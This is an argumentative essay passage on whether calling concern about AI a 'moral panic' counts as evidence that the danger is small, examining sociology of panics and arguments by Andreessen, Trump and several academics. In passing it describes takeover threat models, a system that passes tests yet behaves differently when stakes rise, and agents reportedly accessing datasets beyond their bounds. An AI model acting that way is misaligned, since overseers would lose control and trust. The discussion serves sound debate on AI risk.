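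The same reasoning counts against the argument that a danger must be serious because many people worry about it. If worry is equally common with large and small dangers, it supports neither side. Worry is probably a little more common with large ones, since, as Garland points out, something real triggers most social reactions. The actual situation would then fall somewhere between the top and middle rows, and loud alarm would be weak evidence of danger.

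The bottom row could be right, because people may get used to large dangers and make a fuss about small new ones. Cohen complains that a footballer's injured ankle gets more coverage than a massacre abroad. But to show that this is the usual pattern, someone would have to compare public concern with actual harm in many cases, including ones that caused no alarm. They would then have to argue that AI is a similar case.

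Waiting to see whether the alarm fades does not help much either, because it may fade for reasons unrelated to the danger. Cohen's guesses about why panics end include boredom and changing fashion as well as the danger fizzling out.

The label carries more weight when the speaker is an expert. If a toxicologist calls the protest a panic, a reader might sensibly lower the probability of a large danger from 20 per cent to 5, because the toxicologist knows about lead and has studied the town's water. Once the reader has accounted for the toxicologist's estimate, the word "panic" is no reason to lower the probability again.

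### Cohen's reply and what it needs

Cohen considers the objection to his theory that sociologists have no objective quantities for comparing a reaction with a condition, and no universal moral criteria for calling a response inappropriate. He accepts that the objection would make sense if there were only a collection of individual moral judgements. But he replies that in many panics "the most rudimentary social science methodology" is enough to check the central factual claims.

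Cohen's example of asylum seekers shows how such a check would work. He begins with the words "Assume we know", and supposes that some percentage of applicants lie about their risk of persecution and that officials accept only a small proportion of these false claims, say 20 per cent. His figure of 200 successful false claims a year would then imply about 1,000 false claims, of which 800 fail. An analyst could get these numbers from records without first deciding that the newspapers exaggerate. If a newspaper then wrote that such people are flooding the country, the analyst could use the numbers to refute it without arguing in a circle.

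Cohen's example depends heavily on the words "Assume we know". To count false claims, someone must find out which applicants lied. A few pages earlier, Cohen describes a "culture of disbelief" in which governments and the press start from the belief that these people always lie, so a count of rejected claims would partly measure that belief. His example illustrates the logic, but a real analyst would have to do considerable work to learn what it assumes. Cohen admits that opponents may simply respond with a counter-claim, but he thinks it would be perverse to treat a research finding as just one more claim. He is right, provided the research was done carefully.

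The reply works best when the harm has already happened, someone has recorded it without prejudging the answer, and the alarmed claim is specific enough for the record to contradict. Some claims about AI meet these conditions. Payroll records could refute a claim that AI has already destroyed half the jobs in an industry, and police and bank records could at least test a claim about fraud with cloned voices.

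A future threat has no such record. Cohen is right that "extrapolations to the future are also open to scrutiny", but scrutinizing a forecast achieves less than a count does. Suppose a newspaper predicts 20,000 successful false claims a year within a decade by extending a line through two years of figures. A critic can point out that two years are far too few. The prediction then has no support, but the true number may still turn out to be 200 or 30,000, so the critic hasn't shown that the threat will be small.

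Extrapolation also needs a series of past events of the same kind, and there is none for human extinction. Someone who thinks people exaggerate this risk therefore cannot repeat Cohen's argument with different numbers. They need reasons to think the probability is low, perhaps based on how AI systems work or on what would have to go wrong for everyone to die. Those reasons may be weak, but relying on them is not circular, because further evidence could strengthen them.

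### Watney's objection

Simon Watney's objection, made in a 1987 book on AIDS and the media, would rule out even the count of asylum seekers. Garland explains that if analysts can compare a reaction only with their own representation of reality, nobody can appeal to facts or reason, and power and interest decide which representation wins. Cohen describes a similar position among strict social constructionists, sociologists who treat every account of a social problem as a construction and the sociologist as just another person making claims. If they are right, every verdict of disproportion rests on an unsupported opinion about the threat.

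Garland rejects this view for questions of fact, but he also writes that, strictly speaking, the extent of a problem is never simply "revealed". People dispute it and negotiate over it, and while in some cases they never agree, in others they reach broad agreement based on more or less solid evidence.

Watney is right that nobody compares a reaction with reality directly. The officers who checked the rental lists were also relying on a representation, since a list can contain mistakes and a family can borrow a film from a neighbour. But whether or not they expected to find *Child's Play 3* on the lists, the lists could have shown that they were wrong. A belief that can be checked against a record in this way is more than a point of view. Watney's argument also rules out too much. If there are only competing representations, a critic cannot complain that the press described people with AIDS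 inaccurately, because there are no facts for the press to get wrong.

The objection is stronger for future threats. Two people who disagree about the chance of an AI catastrophe may each judge the other's reaction by their own forecast, and no existing record can show which forecast is right. They can still look for nearer events on which their forecasts differ and check each other's reasoning for mistakes. If neither approach settles the disagreement, each person's judgment of the other's reaction is only as reliable as the forecast it is based on.

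### Explaining a mistake before showing that it is one

According to Garland, most journalism about moral panics only tries to expose them, while sociologists such as Cohen and Hall also try to explain them. The word "panic" suggests a neurosis more than a simple misjudgement, so these sociologists look for the hidden conflict that produced the panic. This can be illuminating if someone has already shown that people misjudged the threat, but otherwise the explanation replaces the argument it depends on.

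In the 1940s, the writer C. S. Lewis named this mistake "Bulverism", after an imaginary inventor, Ezekiel Bulver. Lewis's rule was that you must "show that a man is wrong before you start explaining why", and Bulverism skips the first step. His example, in the essay excerpted by Futility Closet (2023), is a man who has done his accounts and believes he has a large bank balance. Studying the man's psychology won't show whether this is wishful thinking. The only way to find out is to do the sum. If the man's sum is wrong, his wishes may help explain the error, but if it is right, they do not matter.

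A reader's comment on A Pilgrim in Narnia's *The Words C.S. Lewis Made Up* (2017) includes another passage from the essay. Lewis writes that all beliefs have causes, but a reason is a special kind of cause, and the Bulverist tries to show that opponents have causes and no reasons. Someone who fears AI may have picked up the fear from films and also have a sound argument for it, and pointing out the influence of the films does not weaken that argument.

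Philosophers call the wider error of judging a belief true or false by where it came from the genetic fallacy. For example, a homeowner may have bought a smoke alarm because a salesman frightened him, but his house may still catch fire.

The origin of a belief can still matter. A debunking explanation is meant to cast doubt on a belief by tracing it to a cause such as fear, status or profit. Suppose a consultant announces that the town's water is poisoned, and a resident who believed the announcement then learns that a bottled-water company paid for it. If the consultant would have said the same thing whatever the tests showed, the announcement was equally likely whether the danger was large or small. The resident should then return to the probability that was reasonable beforehand, which was 20 per cent in the example of the 100 towns. But the payment gives no reason to go below 20 per cent,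 because it has no effect on whether the water is poisoned.

A good debunking explanation can therefore remove the evidential value of someone's testimony and any confidence based on that testimony alone. It cannot show that the threat is small, and it does not weaken any evidence the person has published, since anyone can check that evidence without trusting them.

### Discounting the people who disagree

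A person who calls concern about AI excessive usually knows that some well-informed people share it, and may be tempted to discount their opinion as panic.

Christensen (2011), in *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, defends a principle he calls Independence, which would forbid this. When someone assesses how far to trust another person's belief on a question, in order to decide whether to revise their own, they should not rely on the reasoning behind their own initial belief.

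Philosophers often illustrate the idea with a restaurant bill. Two friends who are equally good at mental arithmetic work out what each of them owes. Anna gets $43 and Ben gets $45. Anna cannot fairly dismiss Ben's answer on the grounds that the right answer is $43, because that assumes Ben made the mistake, which is the point in dispute. She could discount his answer because of a general fact about him, such as that he had drunk a bottle of wine or, in an example from an interview on disagreement published by 3:16 AM, that he was in kindergarten.

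Independence would rule out the common argument that the threat from AI is small, so the people who fear it are panicking, so their opinion about the threat does not count. It would allow a critic to discount them for reasons from outside the dispute, such as a record of failed predictions on other subjects. Bias can also be such a reason. A listener at a school music contest may give little weight to a father's opinion that his son played best, because what she knows about parents does not depend on her opinion of the boy's playing.

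Independence is controversial. Some counterexamples use questions with a tempting wrong answer. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Someone who nearly said ten cents and then noticed the mistake can reasonably suspect that a friend who says ten cents has made it. Her suspicion is based on reasoning that Independence requires her to set aside. Andrew Moon's *Independence and New Ways to Remain Steadfast in the Face of Disagreement* (2016) presents further counterexamples and a revised principle meant to avoid them.

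Christensen thinks Independence leads towards a conciliatory view (the philosopher Adam Elga's term), on which people who disagree with someone equally reliable should often become less confident. Errol Lord disputes that step in *From Independence to Conciliationism*. If Lord is right, a person could accept Independence without having to move towards an opponent's view.

Elga himself also noticed a practical difficulty in disputes such as the one over abortion. Each side's opinion of the other's judgement depends on dozens of related questions on which they also disagree. If they set those questions aside, they may have no way left to assess each other. Disputes about AI are similar, since people who disagree about extinction often also disagree about how quickly AI will improve and whether its makers can control it. Christensen maintains that the principle, properly understood, does not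 have the bad consequences that some critics feared, and that less conciliatory views face some of the same difficulties.

These objections may show that a person can sometimes keep a belief despite disagreement, even for reasons the other side rejects, but they do not justify using the label as evidence. In the bat-and-ball problem, the person who spotted the trap can point to it, and her friend can then redo the sum. Similarly, a critic of AI concern who has spotted an error in the argument for a large threat can point it out, and readers can examine it for themselves. The error then supports the critic's view, and calling the other side panicked adds no further support.

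### Jenkins's change of mind

Researchers may begin by suspecting that a reaction is excessive, as long as they are willing to find out that it is not. Philip Jenkins had found so much exaggeration elsewhere that he had some reason to suspect it in the alarm about child pornography on the internet. He expected the material to be rare on the web, a claim about the threat that he could check. He wrote "I was wrong" in a passage of *Beyond Tolerance* (2001) that Garland quotes.

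Perring, in a review of *Beyond Tolerance*, reports good evidence that at least thousands of people regularly viewed such images, while the number of prosecutions remained small. Jenkins reached opposite verdicts on two concerns that the public could easily have treated as one. According to Publishers Weekly's review of the book, he argued that politicians, the media and the police had massively over-responded to fairly innocuous adult material and were doing far too little about the abuse of children.

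The evidence about viewers and prosecutions did not depend on whether Jenkins thought the public was panicking. His verdict also needed a standard of proportion, but few people would dispute that images of adults abusing small children call for a stronger response than ordinary pornography does.

If Jenkins had used the label as evidence, he would have had no reason to look. The lack of public outcry might also have misled him. In *Failure to Launch*, Jenkins (2009) later asked why the problem had never set off a moral panic although it seemed to have all the necessary features. The abstract, which Blogscript (2008) posted before publication, points to the technological shortcomings of law-enforcement agencies. If that is right, the public stayed calm partly because the people who would normally have raised the alarm could not see the problem clearly.

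## How writers argue that concern about AI is excessive

In June 2023, about six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the American investor Marc Andreessen published a long essay telling people to stop worrying about AI. Guzman (2023), in *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will ‘eat the world,’*, reported that Andreessen complained of "hysterical fear and paranoia" and likened the mood to a moral panic. A president, newspaper columnists, think-tank researchers and academics have since called concern about AI excessive in similar terms.

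Most writers who call concern about AI a panic also offer other arguments. A reader can test whether any of those arguments bears on the size of the threat by crossing out each "panic" and seeing what reason remains to think the threat is small.

### Andreessen's toaster

Andreessen (2023) argues that concern about AI is excessive because people own and control AI, as they do any other technology, and he contrasts it with the killer robots in films. In a passage quoted by Fortune (2023), he adds that AI has no goals and does not want to kill anyone "because it's not alive", and that it won't come alive any more than a toaster will.

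This argument is about machines rather than the people who fear them, and its strength does not depend on whether anyone has panicked. It is therefore not circular in the way the columnist's argument was. But it is weak, because "wanting" can mean either feeling a desire or merely steering towards a result. A chess program feels no desire to win, yet it finds moves that beat its opponent. Spiegel (2024), in *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence*, describes the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that computers are "intentional systems", to which people can ascribe purposes without treating them as morally responsible.

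Six weeks before Andreessen's essay, the physicist Max Tegmark, who heads the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, wrote in *Time* about how superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) could drive humanity extinct. If it did, he wrote, the reason would probably not be that it had become evil or conscious, but that "it turned competent, with goals misaligned with ours". Andreessen's premise rules out a machine that hates people, but not a competent machine with misaligned goals.

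His argument is circular where it relies on the claim that people control AI, even without the word "panic". The fear is that people will lose control of more capable systems, so a reader with that fear cannot accept continued control as a premise.

One section of the essay is titled "The Baptists and Bootleggers of AI". The phrase comes from an economist's account of bans on alcohol sales, which Baptists supported out of conviction and bootleggers supported for profit. In the AI version, the Baptists are people who sincerely worry about AI, and the bootleggers are companies that hope regulation will keep out their rivals. This may describe the politics accurately, but companies could profit from regulation whether or not AI is harmful, just as bootleggers would have profited from a ban whether or not alcohol was.

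The technology blog Disconnect questioned Andreessen's motives in return. It pointed out that his investment firm had been one of the biggest promoters of cryptocurrency, and suggested that AI was the new story to replace crypto after its collapse. If both sides are right about motives, neither the companies' warnings nor Andreessen's reassurance deserves much weight, and readers still have to find out what AI systems might do.

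In *Marc Andreessen on AI, Technology, and the Future of Humanity* (2026), a conversation with the writer Michael Malice, Andreessen argues that many common fears about technology come from misunderstanding how innovation creates opportunity. This is a reasonable reply to someone who fears unemployment, and economists can test it, but it has little bearing on whether people could lose control of AI.

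### Technopanic

Adam Thierer is a policy analyst at the R Street Institute, an American think tank. In 2013, ten years before Andreessen's essay, he defined "technopanics" as "intense public, political, and academic responses" to new media or technologies. This definition doesn't require the response to be excessive, so an intense response to a new machine that really was killing people would also be a technopanic.

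Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024), in *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, apply the term to AI and combine it with "threat inflation", which does imply excess. They are more careful than Andreessen, saying that the label does not mean the technology is harmless, that algorithms can pose real threats, and that many critics of AI have been levelheaded. They object that terrifying language crowds out sober discussion and pushes policymakers towards strict rules, which could prevent useful inventions. They may well be right, and their claim could be true even if the threat is large. But whether the rules would do more harm than good depends on how much danger they would avert, which readers cannot determine from an op-ed's tone.

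Their list of telltale signs includes apocalyptic religious language, repeated references to films such as *The Terminator*, and calls for sweeping regulation. A reader can spot the religious language without any opinion about AI, but it is harder to see why a call for sweeping regulation should be a symptom of panic. One of their main examples is Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who wants governments to shut down all large AI training runs and to be willing to bomb a rogue data centre. He thinks humanity is almost certain to die otherwise. His proposal may be proportionate if he is right about that, though it is appalling if he is wrong. Treating it as a sign of panic assumes that he is wrong, which makes the argument circular again.

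Weiss-Blatt and her co-authors would have done better to attack Yudkowsky's estimate directly. They also list Tegmark's remark about competence as an example of extreme rhetoric, although its wording is fairly calm. The remark is alarming because of what it claims, and listing it does not answer the claim.

### The label in politics

By September 2026 the heads of several AI companies were backing calls to slow AI down, and the argument about panic had become party-political. President Donald Trump announced on 14 September that he was "the Hoax Buster" and that the latest hoax was the idea that AI would take over and destroy the world. He compared it to warnings about climate change, according to RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026). "Hoax" is a stronger word than "panic" because it implies that someone is lying.

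Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, reports that Trump also telephoned a technology conference and assured the audience that "the robots will not be taking over". Trump asked why chief executives would seek regulations that could cripple their own companies, and argued that a slowdown would squander America's lead over China. The argument about China concerns the harm a slowdown would do, which would matter even if the threat from AI were large. Neither argument gives a reason to expect people to keep control of AI.

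Trump's adviser David Sacks blames the backlash against AI on a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex". Basu recounts that Sacks and his podcast co-hosts suggested the backlash was a coordinated "psyop", or psychological operation, tied to the election season. Even if it was coordinated, the danger could still be real, as it was when campaigners organised against smoking.

Josh Hammer praised Trump's stance four days later in The Patriot Post's *AI Moral Panic Demands Leadership, Not Pandering* (2026). Hammer cites a poll in which 63 per cent of Americans said AI has the potential to "destroy humanity", and calls this a sea change since a poll in December 2025. But the earlier poll asked about data centres, and a person can welcome a data centre while thinking AI might be dangerous.

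The rest of his case takes only a few sentences. He writes that many moral panics have no basis in reality, and gives the Salem witch trials and the restrictions of the COVID-19 pandemic as examples. He asks what AI doomsaying is if not "*digital* COVID", then explains how to lead a country out of a "baseless moral panic". He offers no fact about AI to show that this panic is one of the baseless ones. The comparison with COVID also fits his argument poorly, because the virus killed millions of people. His complaint is about lockdowns, school closures and mask mandates, so the pandemic is at most an example of too strong a response to a real threat.

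Hammer accepts that some concerns are valid, such as a chatbot telling a troubled teenager how to harm herself. His verdict on extinction is the only one he gives no support for.

Lind's (2026) column, *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*, makes a better argument than its headline suggests. He argues that existing laws, with some modifications, are adequate for any threat from AI. He quotes Lina Khan, a former head of the US Federal Trade Commission, as saying that law enforcers can already charge companies and their chief executives for releasing dangerous or unvetted products. He also thinks lawmakers should treat AI as a tool with separate uses in medicine, commerce and defence, because there is no "one" AI.

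Lind's argument is mainly about the right kind of response. It may be a good argument for defective products, where it doesn't depend on defects being rare. Extinction is harder to address this way because courts mostly act after someone has suffered harm, and nobody could sue after human extinction. Existing law would be adequate for that risk only if prosecutors could stop a dangerous system in time, or if such a system is very unlikely to appear. Lind needs to defend one of those premises, and calling the fear a panic doesn't support either of them.

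### An alarm raised by companies

_What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?_ (Luccioni and LaCroix, 2026) is the most developed academic version of the charge. Sasha Luccioni studies the environmental impact of AI, and Travis LaCroix is a researcher at Durham University. They share few political sympathies with Trump or Andreessen. They think AI companies are doing serious damage, and that fear of extinction helps the companies get away with it.

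Their argument begins with the word "AI", which people use for chatbots, hiring software, small programs that look for cancer in medical images, and superintelligent machines that nobody has built. They describe protests where posters of killer robots appear alongside statistics about chatbots' water use. They argue that people who treat all of this as a single thing come to imagine one powerful agent with a will of its own. AI companies like to present their products the same way, so angry protesters end up advertising the technology they oppose.

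Luccioni and LaCroix then apply Cohen's theory, defining a moral panic as an episode in which a stylised threat to society's values generates outrage that "far exceeds objective harms". They think the panic about AI inverts the classical pattern in two respects. Its main promoters are the chief executives, chief scientists and investors of the leading AI companies rather than outside moralists, and its folk devil is a fictional, superhumanly capable version of commercial software rather than a marginalised group. Saying that a product could destroy civilisation makes it sound powerful, which attracts investment. The claim can also justify licensing rules that large companies can afford and small ones cannot. Meanwhile, the public gives less attention to strained power grids, depleted water supplies, surveillance and the use of artists' work without permission.

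The definition contains the whole disproportionality criterion, so the paper needs an estimate of the threat. It offers some evidence about one kind of worry, that AI companions (chatbots designed as friends or partners) will isolate their users, citing empirical research indicating that such fears are often exaggerated. This support is independent because a study of users' loneliness could have shown the opposite.

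Luccioni and LaCroix call the extinction scenarios "speculative" and "hypothetical", and say that artificial general intelligence and superintelligence do not exist and may never exist, which leaves open the possibility that they will. The paper gives no probability of catastrophe and no argument that it must be low.

The phrase "objective harms" obscures this gap because it can mean either realised or expected harm. If it means realised harm, then outrage about an unprecedented disaster exceeds the harm by definition until the disaster happens, so every warning of one counts as a panic. If it includes expected harm, the authors need to give a probability that the disaster will happen. Their verdict on extinction therefore rests on an unsupported premise about the threat. Unlike the columnist, they do not infer that the threat is small from the fact that people are panicking. They are more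 like the onlooker who, before anyone had tested the water, asked why the town had turned on the factory owner.

The vagueness of the term "AI" does not show that concern about AI is excessive. The word "chemicals" covers both table salt and arsenic, but its vagueness does not make arsenic safer. Someone who fears loss of control can say which systems they mean. Ambiguity also gives no more reason for calm than for alarm. Spiegel, who agrees that people overestimate the danger of extinction, writes that unclear terms such as "intelligence" and "autonomy" can encourage hopes as well as fears.

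### What survives if the threat is large

Much of the paper does not depend on the verdict about extinction. Its main claims need different things:

| Claim | Does it need a small threat of catastrophe? | What would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Company leaders are the main source of the alarm | No | A record of who gave the warnings, and when |
| Warnings help companies attract investment | No | Investors' decisions before and after warnings |
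| Strict licensing favours large companies | No | Compliance costs for large and small firms |
| Talk of catastrophe diverts attention from present harms | No | Experiments and studies of news coverage |
| Society would do better to attend to present harms instead | Usually | Estimates of both threats and of what can be done about each |
| Outrage far exceeds the harm | Yes | An estimate of the threat and a standard of proportion |

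The claim about company leaders is probably too strong. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues collected examples of extreme rhetoric in 2024 from Yudkowsky, Tegmark, the historian Yuval Harari and the newspaper columnist Peggy Noonan, among others, and none of these four ran a large AI company. Luccioni and LaCroix also mention warnings from some of the field's most revered researchers and open letters with thousands of signatures. Company leaders may well have become the loudest voices since. The science writer Philip Ball makes a similar complaint, and the summary of his argument in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* describes the extinction story as "imposed by the AI industry itself".

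If the companies do profit from fear, that is a debunking explanation of their warnings. Like the payment to the consultant who warned about the town's water, it gives readers a reason to discount the companies' word, but it does not make the danger smaller. Critics could also find a commercial motive for the opposite behaviour. If the companies had said that their products were perfectly safe, critics could have pointed out that reassurance sells too. Trump looked at the same calls for regulation and wondered why any company would want something so bad for business. Samrat X and Sharma (2026) write in *The men building AI want us to fear it* that the leaders who back a slowdown may have self-serving reasons, but that dismissing the danger could still be catastrophic.

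The licensing argument is the most useful of these claims for lawmakers. Rules that only three or four companies can afford to follow would concentrate power in the companies that Luccioni and LaCroix distrust, which is a drawback even if the rules prevent a catastrophe. A lawmaker who fears extinction has just as much reason to care about this concentration of power, because rules that protect a few firms from competition may not make those firms careful.

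In July 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) developed by OpenAI went onto the internet and accessed datasets held by Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Luccioni and LaCroix object that talk of "rogue" agents presents a company's security failure as a quirk of the technology. They are right that a company should answer for what its software does. But a company can be responsible for software it did not control, just as a dog's owner is liable for a bite even if the dog slipped its lead. An incident can be a company's fault and also a small example of what worries people about more capable systems.

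Writers who criticize concern about existential risk from AI for diverting attention from its immediate harms need to compare the two threats first. A town that stops repairing potholes to fight a flood is right to divert its attention. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) also found evidence against the claim that this diversion happens, in survey experiments with 10,800 people reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*.

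In *AI and the falling sky*, an article in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*, Nancy Jecker and colleagues also worry about what people neglect when existential risk gets most of the attention. They open with a Buddhist story about a hare that feels a fruit fall on its head, decides that the earth is ending and runs. The other hares follow, and soon deer, buffalo, tigers and elephants are stampeding too. Jecker and colleagues use the story to caution against "calamity thinking" about AI, and cite warnings from Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk, Bill Gates and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

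In the traditional tale, a lion stops the stampede, goes back to the tree with the hare and finds the fruit. The story works as a warning against panic because the lion checked what had frightened the hare. The animals would have run the same way from a real earthquake, so the lion could not have judged from the stampede alone whether the danger was real. The article goes on to consider how likely existential risk is, and its argument depends on that discussion. Its advice not to consider existential risk in isolation is sound however likely the risk is.

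### Arguing that the danger is small

*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, argued in July 2023 that extinction caused by a rogue superintelligence is possible but extremely unlikely. Three of the four authors were academics in Montreal who work on AI, and the fourth, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, was a researcher at Google. They assume for the sake of argument that superintelligence will exist, and ask how it could kill everyone.

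They write that one species wipes out another by competing for resources, by hunting or over-consuming it, or by altering its environment, and they do not think AI fits any of these cases. AI does not compete with people for resources, because people supply its electricity, chips and networks, and a superintelligence would presumably see that it needed people. It could not hunt people unless someone gave it control of weapons of mass destruction. Its effect on the climate is up to the people who build data centres. To do without humans, AI would need a fully automated economy, from mining to chip factories, and each step towards one would be a "checkpoint" where people could notice the danger and intervene.

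The essay's argument does not depend on anyone having panicked. Accusing those who disagree of moral panic would add no evidence that automated mines are hard to build or that checkpoints are reliable. Richards and colleagues assume that most researchers who raise the alarm are sincere.

Their premises can be wrong, though, and a reader can see where. An AI system's dependence on people protects them only while it lasts. Even then, it gives the system a reason to keep only enough workers alive to run the power stations, which falls well short of mutualism. The checkpoints work only if someone uses them, and the evidence since 2023 on whether people do is mixed. Luccioni and LaCroix report that San Francisco, New York State and Thailand have temporarily halted the construction of data centres, so people can intervene when they want to. They also report that companies have installed fossil-fuel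 generators on site to avoid waiting for grid connections or permits, so the people at a checkpoint may want to get past it quickly.

One of the essay's arguments is weaker than the rest. Richards and colleagues suspect that most AI researchers would not want to stop all AI research or bomb data centres, and infer that these researchers must regard extinction as a distant likelihood. But a researcher who thought the chance was one in twenty might carry on because stopping alone would change nothing, or because the work might also cure diseases. Inferring the size of a threat from a mild reaction is no more reliable than inferring it from a loud one.

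The essay also compares fear of AI to Pascal's wager, the argument that the threat of eternal damnation makes it rational to believe in God, however unlikely it is that God exists. If an outcome is infinitely bad, any probability above zero makes it outweigh everything else, and reasoned debate ends. The essay is right to reject infinities, but worry about extinction does not depend on them. A one in ten thousand chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 800,000 expected deaths, a finite number that governments can compare with other dangers.

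The essay supports some research on existential risk from AI and denies only that the risk should be a global priority on a par with pandemics and nuclear war. That conclusion needs a standard of proportion as well as a low probability, and the essay takes its standard from asteroid deflection, on which societies spend relatively little. But astronomers can use craters and sky surveys to estimate how often asteroids strike, whereas the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI is what the essay has to establish.

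Weiss-Blatt and colleagues cite the essay in their primer on technopanic, but they make its claim stronger. Richards and colleagues wrote that concern about extinction "could have distorting effects" on research funding and regulation, while Weiss-Blatt and colleagues write that it "is likely having" them. The original claim is safer, and neither version bears on how dangerous AI is.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations change slowly even when inventions arrive quickly. They also doubt that a system prone to misreading its instructions disastrously would ever get much power, because it would have to handle less important decisions reliably before anyone trusted it with important ones, and its failures would reveal the problem.

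These claims are about businesses and machines, so they are not circular either. But good performance on minor tasks is reassuring only if the system behaves the same way when more is at stake, and a system that had learned to pass tests might not. Slow adoption by cautious hospitals also does not protect against a reckless company or an accident in the laboratory that builds the system. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, disputed the expected pace in a reply called *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), arguing that people were already adopting AI quickly. Later that year, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote a joint article with members of the group, in which both sides agreed that AI able to match humans in every area would not be a normal technology if it were widely used within a few years. Much of their disagreement is therefore about whether and when such systems will arrive,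 and evidence can help settle that.

A sceptic can also argue that the case for a large threat is weak. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) searched two academic databases in September 2024 and found 233 publications on AI and existential risk. After removing duplicates and unsuitable publications, they kept 81 peer-reviewed papers, each read by at least two of the three researchers. They found bold but often unsubstantiated claims, including speculative calculations of tipping points and definitions of AI that rely on machines becoming conscious. This support for the sceptic's view is independent of public concern, since the papers would contain the same flaws whether or not the public was alarmed.

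Bareis and colleagues left out blogs, books and commentaries because they wanted peer-reviewed work, though they note that these sources dominate the debate about existential risk. Their review may therefore have missed some of the best arguments as well as many of the worst. The threat could also be large even if the arguments for it are poor.

*Big bang, low bar* is a 2024 reply to critics including the editors of *Nature*, who had called talk of existential risk "fearmongering". It argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. A sceptic who has shown that extinction is unlikely has therefore made progress, but still has to say whether "unlikely" means one in a hundred or one in a billion.

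## Signs of exaggeration that can be checked without knowing the threat

A person can notice that a popular story about AI is false, or that a frightening statistic has no source, without knowing how dangerous AI is. Sociologists have tried to turn such observations into a test for moral panic. If panics have recognisable signs, a researcher could use them to identify a panic without estimating the threat, and the verdict would not be circular.

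### Bad figures and misplaced attention

Critcher, summarising Goode and Ben-Yehuda's book, gives two signs of disproportion: people exaggerate or invent statistics, and they deny that other activities do as much harm or more. Goode and Ben-Yehuda's own examples suggest a third, that concern rises while the harm does not. Between 1937 and 1950, a dozen American states and the District of Columbia passed laws against "sexual psychopaths", typically after a few widely reported crimes. Neither the fear nor the law followed an increase in sex crimes in any of these places.

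Their most detailed example of a doubtful statistic concerns forced prostitution. In 2000 Congress passed a law stating that traffickers bring 50,000 women and children into the United States each year, and a Justice Department official put the figure at 100,000. The government spent $28.5 million on the problem in 2006 and found very few victims. One agency in Dallas spent a year alerting hospitals, police stations and shelters, and found three victims. Justice Department officials also announced a 600 per cent increase in trafficking cases, but when a reporter asked for the absolute numbers, they could not document any.

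A reader can follow all of this without knowing how many victims there really were, and it is a good reason to distrust the official figures. Goode and Ben-Yehuda go further, concluding that the practice is "extremely rare, virtually nonexistent" in the United States. They may be right, but traffickers hide their victims, and victims may be afraid of the police. A low number of discovered cases could therefore reflect either a small problem or a poor search for a large one. Rejecting the figure of 50,000 victims should still leave a wide range of possible numbers.

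The other two indicators do require knowledge of the harm. Goode and Ben-Yehuda compare "road rage", which killed a couple of dozen American motorists a year, with drink-driving, which killed about 16,000. They can make this comparison because someone counted both sets of deaths. To show in the same way that fear of extinction from AI is excessive, someone would first have to estimate the chance of extinction.

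*Meth and Moral Panics, Part Two*, a post on the drug-history blog Points, sorts the mistakes that researchers find in panics into five kinds. People can be wrong about how common a behaviour is, whether it is new, how much harm it does, how that harm compares with others, or what sort of problem it is. All five are mistakes about the threat, so a researcher who alleges one has to know something about it. Maneri, who has studied panics over urban security in Italy, doubts that the usual sources of this knowledge are independent of the alarm. He argues that crime data and opinion polls largely reflect changing practices, priorities and definitions.

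### Goode's list of clues

In his 2008 article, Goode offers a different set of signs, which depend more on how people talk and behave:

- People pass on atrocity stories that turn out to be false.
- The rhetoric about the threat reaches boiling point.
- People cite unusual bad outcomes as if they were typical.
- Reporters, citizens and legislators do not bother to check whether terrible things are happening.
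- Many people use words such as "plague", "scourge", "unprecedented" and "terrifying".
- Politicians propose laws that suspend routine constitutional guarantees.
- Activists find a way to work their own causes into the campaign.

Goode calls these signs clues, and he words most of them cautiously. He says a false atrocity story makes it "possible" that a moral panic is under way, and very heated rhetoric makes it probable.

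A researcher could look for several of these clues in old newspapers, but the newspapers cannot show whether the clues are less common when the danger is real. Goode illustrates his argument with drug scares that he already regards as panics. Similarly, a doctor who examined only people with flu would find that most of them cough, but would not learn whether a cough distinguishes flu from a cold.

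### LSD in the 1960s

Goode's main case is the American alarm over LSD. In 1966 the chairman of New Jersey's drug study commission called the drug the greatest threat facing the country, "more dangerous than the Vietnam war". Newspapers falsely reported that six young men on LSD had stared at the sun until they went blind. In *Don’t Kill My Buzz, Man!*, a thesis on the American ban on psychedelic drugs, Sproul (2021) found dozens of sensational headlines from the period, including "LSD Victim Felt He Was Devil Stealing Souls". Hospital visits and arrests connected with these drugs remained uncommon.

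The most damaging story about LSD came from scientists, who reported in *Science* in March 1967 that the drug damaged the chromosomes in human white blood cells. The news spread nationwide. Goode considers the research shoddy and says that any responsible reporter could have telephoned an expert to ask about its methods. In 1971 Dishotsky and colleagues published a careful refutation, which received far less coverage than the original claim. That difference is good evidence that the press was selecting for bad news.

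The episode also shows that false stories are hard to use as a sign of exaggeration while an alarm is still going on. For four years, anyone who worried about chromosomes could cite a paper in a leading journal. A parent who did so in 1968 was mistaken, but the worry was not obviously out of proportion to the published evidence. Goode's reporter might have learned of the doubts by telephoning one expert, but most parents had no such expert to call.

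The best support for Goode's verdict is evidence about the drug itself. Sproul cites a 1960 review in which the LSD researcher Sidney Cohen covered more than 25,000 therapy sessions and found no serious, prolonged physical side effects. Cohen concluded that such drugs were safe "with proper precautions". This is weaker evidence about a teenager taking an unknown dose at a party. But the review predates the alarm, and its results did not depend on anyone's opinion of the headlines.

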